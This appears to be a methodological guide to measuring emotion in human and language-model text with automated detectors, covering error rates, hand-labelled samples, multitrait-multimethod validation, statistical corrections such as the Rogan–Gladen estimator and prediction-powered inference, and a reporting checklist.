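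Errors in automatic labels can easily change a study's conclusion. In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues had 18 language models redo the labels for 37 social science tasks, including one on emotions. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each model's labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in the UK contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time and the smallest about 50 percent, compared with about 62 percent for random conclusions.

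The 31 percent is an average of two error rates. With GPT-4o's labels, the researchers found a significant difference in 26 percent of the cases where human labels showed none, and missed or reversed 36 percent of the differences that human labels showed.

Some of these errors are minor, because a result counts as a wrong conclusion even if it only moves from just below the significance threshold to just above it. The models are also old. But most of the hypotheses compared one group of human texts with another, and a labeller's error rates probably differ even more between human and model text, so studies of emotion in model text could reach wrong conclusions more often.

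### Fix the target and the instrument in advance

Before scoring anything, an evaluator should write down what the scores will measure, because this determines which labels count as correct. Readers can label expressed or perceived anger, but a claim about a functional emotion also needs evidence about behaviour. Deciding this early prevents the evaluator from treating a study of how often a chatbot apologises as evidence of its remorse.

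The evaluator should also choose the detector, its prompt and its threshold in advance. Baumann and colleagues combined 18 models with five to seven prompts per task. In 94.4 percent of the comparisons where human labels showed no difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference. In 68.3 percent of the comparisons where there was a real difference, at least one combination reversed its direction. A researcher who tries several set-ups and reports the most striking result can therefore report a false or reversed difference, even without meaning to cheat.

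Improving a judge's prompt is still worthwhile if the evaluator tests the final version on new texts. In *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models*, Anglin, Milan and colleagues (2026) tried more than a thousand prompts for finding psychological concepts in people's writing. The best prompt agreed with human labels up to 22 percent better than an ineffective one for gratitude, and up to 65 percent better for concepts that require more interpretation. They recommend choosing the prompt on one set of labelled texts and measuring its accuracy on another. Results on the first set will overstate the chosen prompt's accuracy, partly because the best of a thousand prompts will have scored well there by chance.

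### Collect comparable texts

People and models should write about the same topics, in the same genre, at similar lengths and with the same instructions. Otherwise, even a correctly measured difference between their texts may come from the task. If the only human text available is existing posts, the evaluator can pay a smaller group of people to do the model's task and check whether what they write resembles the posts.

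Length matters most for judges that score a reply by its worst line. Suppose such a judge wrongly flags 2 percent of calm sentences as distressed. A calm reply of 10 sentences then has an 18 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.98^10), and one of 40 sentences has a 55 percent chance. A model that writes the longer replies would seem three times as distressed as one that writes the shorter ones. Discarding long replies would fix this, but it could also remove replies in which distress really does escalate. Scoring the same number of randomly chosen sentences from each reply avoids both problems, although it gives the judge less context.

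### Label a random sample by hand

The most important check is whether the detector makes the same mistakes on every source. To test this, several readers should label a random sample from each source without knowing who wrote the texts or how the detector scored them. The evaluator can then compare the readers' labels with the detector's and report sensitivity and specificity separately for human-written text and for each model's text.

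A simple random sample works poorly for rare emotions. If 2 percent of replies express desperation, 200 random replies will include about four that do, which is too few to estimate sensitivity. The evaluator can label more of the flagged replies, but then has to weight the results.

Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 replies. Readers label all 50, along with 150 of the 950 unflagged replies, and find 40 desperate replies among the flagged ones and 3 among the unflagged ones. Each unflagged reply in the sample represents about 6.3 unflagged replies in the full set, so the detector probably missed about 19 desperate replies in total. That puts its sensitivity at about 40 out of 59, or 68 percent. Counting only the 3 misses found in the sample would overstate it as 40 out of 43, or 93 percent.

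The sample of human-scored responses also has to be large enough for each model. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) had human raters score 300 of 2,500 model responses, chosen to include every model and the full range of scores from judge models. With 25 models, that averages 12 responses each, which is enough to check the judges overall but not to find out whether they misread one particular model.

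Bean and colleagues also recommend analysing the errors. If most false alarms for remorse are polite apologies, the evaluator can warn readers that the detector can mistake politeness for remorse. Researchers need to do this even when people find the task easy, because Baumann and colleagues found no significant link between how well human labellers agreed on a task and how often a model's labels led to wrong conclusions.

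### Test the detector on altered texts

Accuracy on ordinary texts doesn't reveal whether a detector depends on emotion words. To find out, an evaluator can remove those words from an emotional text while keeping its meaning, and add them to a neutral text. These invented examples are for an anger detector:

| Text | Anger a reader would perceive | What a wrong score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
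| "I'm furious that you deleted my files." | Strong | The detector misses even explicit anger |
| "You deleted my files. Never touch my computer again." | Strong | The detector needs emotion words |
| "The answer to 7 down is 'purple'." | None | The detector sees anger in ordinary text |
| "The answer to 7 down is 'furious'." | None | Emotion words alone trigger the detector |

In a real study, the evaluator would alter texts by both people and models and have readers check the results, since models often fail to remove or preserve emotion when asked. A language model that rewrites people's texts will also make them sound more like model text. The evaluator therefore needs a second set of paraphrases that keep the emotion words, so that any difference in scores between the two sets comes from the missing words rather than the rewriting.

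A detector that fails these tests can still be useful. A lexicon should give a lower score when the emotion words disappear, and that is fine if the study claims only that one source uses more emotion words than another.

Probes need similar controls. Shou and Guan (2026), in *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models*, studied what drives the representation of jealousy in eight open models. They expected it to depend on how far ahead a rival is and how much the person cares about the area where the rival is ahead. As a placebo, they also varied whether the story took place on a Tuesday or a Thursday. If the weekday also affected the representation, the method would be picking up incidental details of the stories. A weekday is an easy test, though, because it has so little to do with feelings. Something unpleasant but unrelated to jealousy, such as bad weather,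 would be a harder one.

### Hide the author and change the judge

Judges, human or automated, should see texts without the author's name or giveaways such as "As an AI". This won't hide the author completely, because model text often has a recognisable style. To measure how much the stated author affects the scores, an evaluator can give a judge the same texts twice, described once as written by a person and once as written by an AI. Any consistent change in the scores comes from the description.

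A judge model may also favour text that resembles its own. In the 25-model study, judges did not rate models from their own company, so only GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 rated Google's models. This prevents self-preference, but it also means that a different panel rates each company's models. If Gemini is the most lenient judge, Google's models will look worse than the rest just because Gemini never rates them. Evaluators could correct for this by having all the judges rate the same human texts, which would show how strict each one is.

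Evaluators can test results like Soligo and colleagues' frustration scores by changing the judge. A ranking that changes with the judge isn't reliable, but one that stays the same could still reflect a mistake the judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* uses human ratings as its main standard for this reason.

### Repeat with a different kind of instrument

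Two classifiers trained on GoEmotions are likely to share many errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that a finding is real. An evaluator learns more by repeating the measurement with a different kind of instrument, such as a lexicon if the first was a judge model. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes a method psychologists still use to interpret such results. Marsh et al. recently extended the method.

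Campbell and Fiske start from the idea that every score reflects both the trait and the method used to measure it. A teacher who likes a pupil may rate her as more honest and more polite, so the two ratings will correlate even if honesty and politeness are unrelated. To separate trait from method, researchers take at least two traits and two methods, measure every trait with every method, and calculate all the correlations. The table gives invented results for anger and sadness in two studies.

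| Correlation between | Study that passes | Study that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Anger by lexicon and anger by judge model | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Anger by lexicon and sadness by judge model | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Anger by lexicon and sadness by lexicon | 0.30 | 0.65 |

Campbell and Fiske set four requirements:

- Different measures of the same trait should correlate clearly above zero.
- That correlation should be higher than the one between different traits measured by different methods.
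- It should also be higher than the correlation between different traits measured by the same method.
- The traits should relate to each other in the same way whichever method is used. If the lexicon puts anger closer to disgust than to sadness, the judge should too.

In the failing study, the lexicon's anger scores correlate more strongly with its own sadness scores than with the judge's anger scores. The lexicon may mostly be measuring how emotional a text is overall. Evaluators who reported only the 0.25 correlation between the two sets of anger scores might describe it as modest but encouraging agreement, even though the lexicon's anger scores correlate almost as strongly with the judge's sadness scores.

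Many respected measures fail this test. In one of Campbell and Fiske's examples, from 1934, schoolchildren's ratings of each other's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of each other's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association measure of courtesy. The test can be too strict for emotions that really occur together, such as anger and disgust, so an evaluator should include some pairs that usually don't, such as anger and joy.

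Researchers can also explain a failure away. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) measured 26 traits, such as neuroticism and attitude to risk, in 5,001 Reddit posts. They extracted features from each post with a set of lexicons and separately with GPT-4o, then had GPT-4o fill in personality questionnaires from each set of features. The two scores for each trait correlated at only 0.06 on average, and never above 0.12.

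Harry and colleagues attribute the low correlation between the lexicon and GPT-4o scores to calibration, meaning that the two methods give different absolute values. But a correlation doesn't change when one method consistently gives higher scores or uses a wider range, so calibration can't explain it. They also report that within a single post, the two methods' profiles over all 26 traits correlated at 0.71. However, some of the questionnaires run from 1 to 5 and others up to 7, and the published formula appears to use the raw scores, so the profiles of two unrelated posts might correlate almost as strongly. Comparing one post's lexicon profile with another post's GPT-4o profile would show whether they do.

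*EviDial* (2026), a study of depression in text, got a better result. It used five protocols to judge whether there was enough information to assess each of nine symptoms. Judgments of the same symptom under different protocols correlated at 0.74 on average, compared with 0.31 for different symptoms under the same protocol. The paper still warns that these correlations don't confirm construct validity. All five protocols might make the same error, and judging that a symptom can be assessed doesn't establish that someone has it.

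### Correct the rates

Once the evaluator knows a detector's error rates on a source, simple algebra can remove their effect on the totals. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate turns the earlier formula for the observed rate into:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

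*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula, which statisticians call the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

In the invented comparison from earlier, a detector labelled 38 percent of people's texts and 19 percent of a model's texts as angry. Its sensitivity and specificity were 0.80 and 0.90 on human text, and 0.40 and 0.95 on model text. The corrected rates are:

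- People: (0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40
- Model: (0.19 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.40 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.14 / 0.35 = 0.40

The correction removes the apparent gap of 19 points, but only if the evaluator uses separate error rates for each source. Using the human-text error rates for both would give the model a rate of 0.09 / 0.70, or 13 percent, and widen the false gap from 19 to 27 points.

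*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this, although it concerns the correctness of answers rather than emotion. Mistral Large judged the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, to biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95 percent interval that excluded zero.

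### Weak detectors and small samples

The correction divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags angry and calm texts equally often. A small divisor magnifies errors. If the observed rate is off by 2 points, the corrected rate is off by about 3 points when the divisor is 0.70, 6 points when it is 0.35, and 20 points when it is 0.10. In Fiedler's biology case, the divisor was 0.09 for Gemma. Giving each model its own error rates removed the false confidence, but the interval for the difference then ran from −64 to +53 points.

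The error rates are also estimates. If readers label 200 of the model's texts and find 80 angry ones, an estimated sensitivity of 0.40 could reflect a true value anywhere from about 0.29 to 0.51. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a formula for a confidence interval around the corrected rate that includes this uncertainty. It gives an example in which about 200 labels bring the interval's width below 10 points.

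The interval in that example is unusually narrow. The judge flags 30 percent of texts, the same as its false-alarm rate, so the estimated true rate is about 0, and the formula cuts off the half of the interval below 0. If the same judge flagged 50 percent of texts, 200 labels would give an interval about 21 points wide.

With 200 labels, an evaluator might do better to ignore the detector and report only the rate from the readers' labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected rate is more precise than the rate from labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to be above about 0.85, even in the best case, where half the texts are positive. None of the seven judge models they tested was accurate enough on comparisons of chatbot replies, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

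### Combining hand labels with detector scores

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name, makes better use of the hand labels. In its simplest form, the evaluator takes the detector's rate on the unlabelled texts and adds the average difference between readers and detector on the labelled ones:

estimate = detector's rate on unlabelled texts + (readers' rate − detector's rate on labelled texts)

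Suppose the detector flags anger in 19 percent of the unlabelled texts. In the labelled texts, it flags 18 percent, while readers find anger in 40 percent. The estimate is 19 + (40 − 18), or 41 percent. A more flexible version multiplies both detector rates by a weight, λ. When λ is 0, the estimate uses only the hand labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the detector is biased.

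The table compares the methods on the invented anger example. Readers labelled 200 random texts per source, and the detector also scored 1,000 others. The margins are 95 percent confidence margins.

| Method | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Detector with the error-rate correction | 40% ± 8 | 40% ± 16 |
| Hand labels alone | 40% ± 7 | 40% ± 7 |
| Prediction-powered inference with the best λ | 40% ± 5 | 40% ± 6 |

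Adding the detector improves only slightly on using the hand labels alone, and it helps less with the model's text, where the detector is weaker. The method also needs labels from a random sample of the texts in the study, because labels from an older collection with a different share of angry texts can make the estimate wrong. The error-rate correction can still work with those older labels, as long as the detector's sensitivity and specificity have stayed the same.

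Design-based supervised learning extends this approach to regressions, for example to test whether anger rises with each rejection after allowing for the length of the reply. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) introduced the method and reports low bias across 18 labelling tasks. Readers label a random sample of the texts, and the detector's errors on that sample are used to correct for its errors on the rest. If readers label one text in five and find that the detector missed an angry one, that text's value rises from 0 to 5, because it stands for about five such misses. The method corrects totals and trends, but it doesn't identify which individual replies are angry, and it depends on accurate hand labels.

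Baumann and colleagues found that design-based supervised learning and a related method reduced false positives but raised the rate of missed effects by up to 60 percentage points compared with mixing human and model labels. The false positive rate was about 10 percent with 100 human labels alone and 30 to 38 percent with the uncorrected mixtures. With 1,000 human labels and no model, the overall rate of wrong conclusions was still about 20 percent. Evaluators can easily miss small real differences with any of these methods.

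### Costs and limits

If three readers spend 30 seconds each on every short reply, labelling 200 replies from each of two sources takes 10 hours of their combined time. Measuring the gap between the sources to within 5 points from hand labels alone would take about 740 replies per source, or 37 hours. If the readers instead labelled 200 long conversations at 10 minutes each, they would need 100 hours for every model. A new version of a model may change the detector's error rates, so the evaluator has to check at least some new labels after each release.

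These checks cost little compared with training a model, but they are a burden for an academic team comparing 20 models. Such a team could compare fewer models and test each one properly, or publish only claims about wording, which need less checking.

Even a perfect result would describe only what these readers perceive in these texts. Other readers, especially those more used to chatbots, might perceive something else. The procedure also can't explain why a model writes angrily, and it can't measure felt emotion because the evaluator has no correct labels for it.

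### A reporting checklist

Fiedler recommends that researchers report how they corrected their scores, the judge's error rates for each model, and what their confidence intervals cover. He also recommends weaker claims when the judge performs badly. The checklist below applies this advice to emotion detection, with entries from an invented study that uses the anger example.

| What to report | Example |
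|---|---|
| Target | Anger that readers perceive in a single reply |
| Texts | 1,200 replies per source to the same posts, with the same instructions and length limit |
| Instrument | Name, version, prompt and threshold, all chosen before scoring, plus any others tried |
| Hand labels | 200 random replies per source, three readers each, authors hidden, with the readers' agreement |
| Error rates | People: sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90. Model: 0.40 and 0.95. Intervals for all four |
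| Altered texts | Change in score after removing or adding emotion words, for each source |
| Other instruments | Correlation of 0.60 for anger across two methods, and 0.30 for anger and sadness within one |
| Result | Raw rates of 38% and 19%, corrected to 40% ± 5 and 40% ± 6 |
| Claim | Readers perceive anger about equally often in both sources, though a gap of up to 8 points either way is possible |
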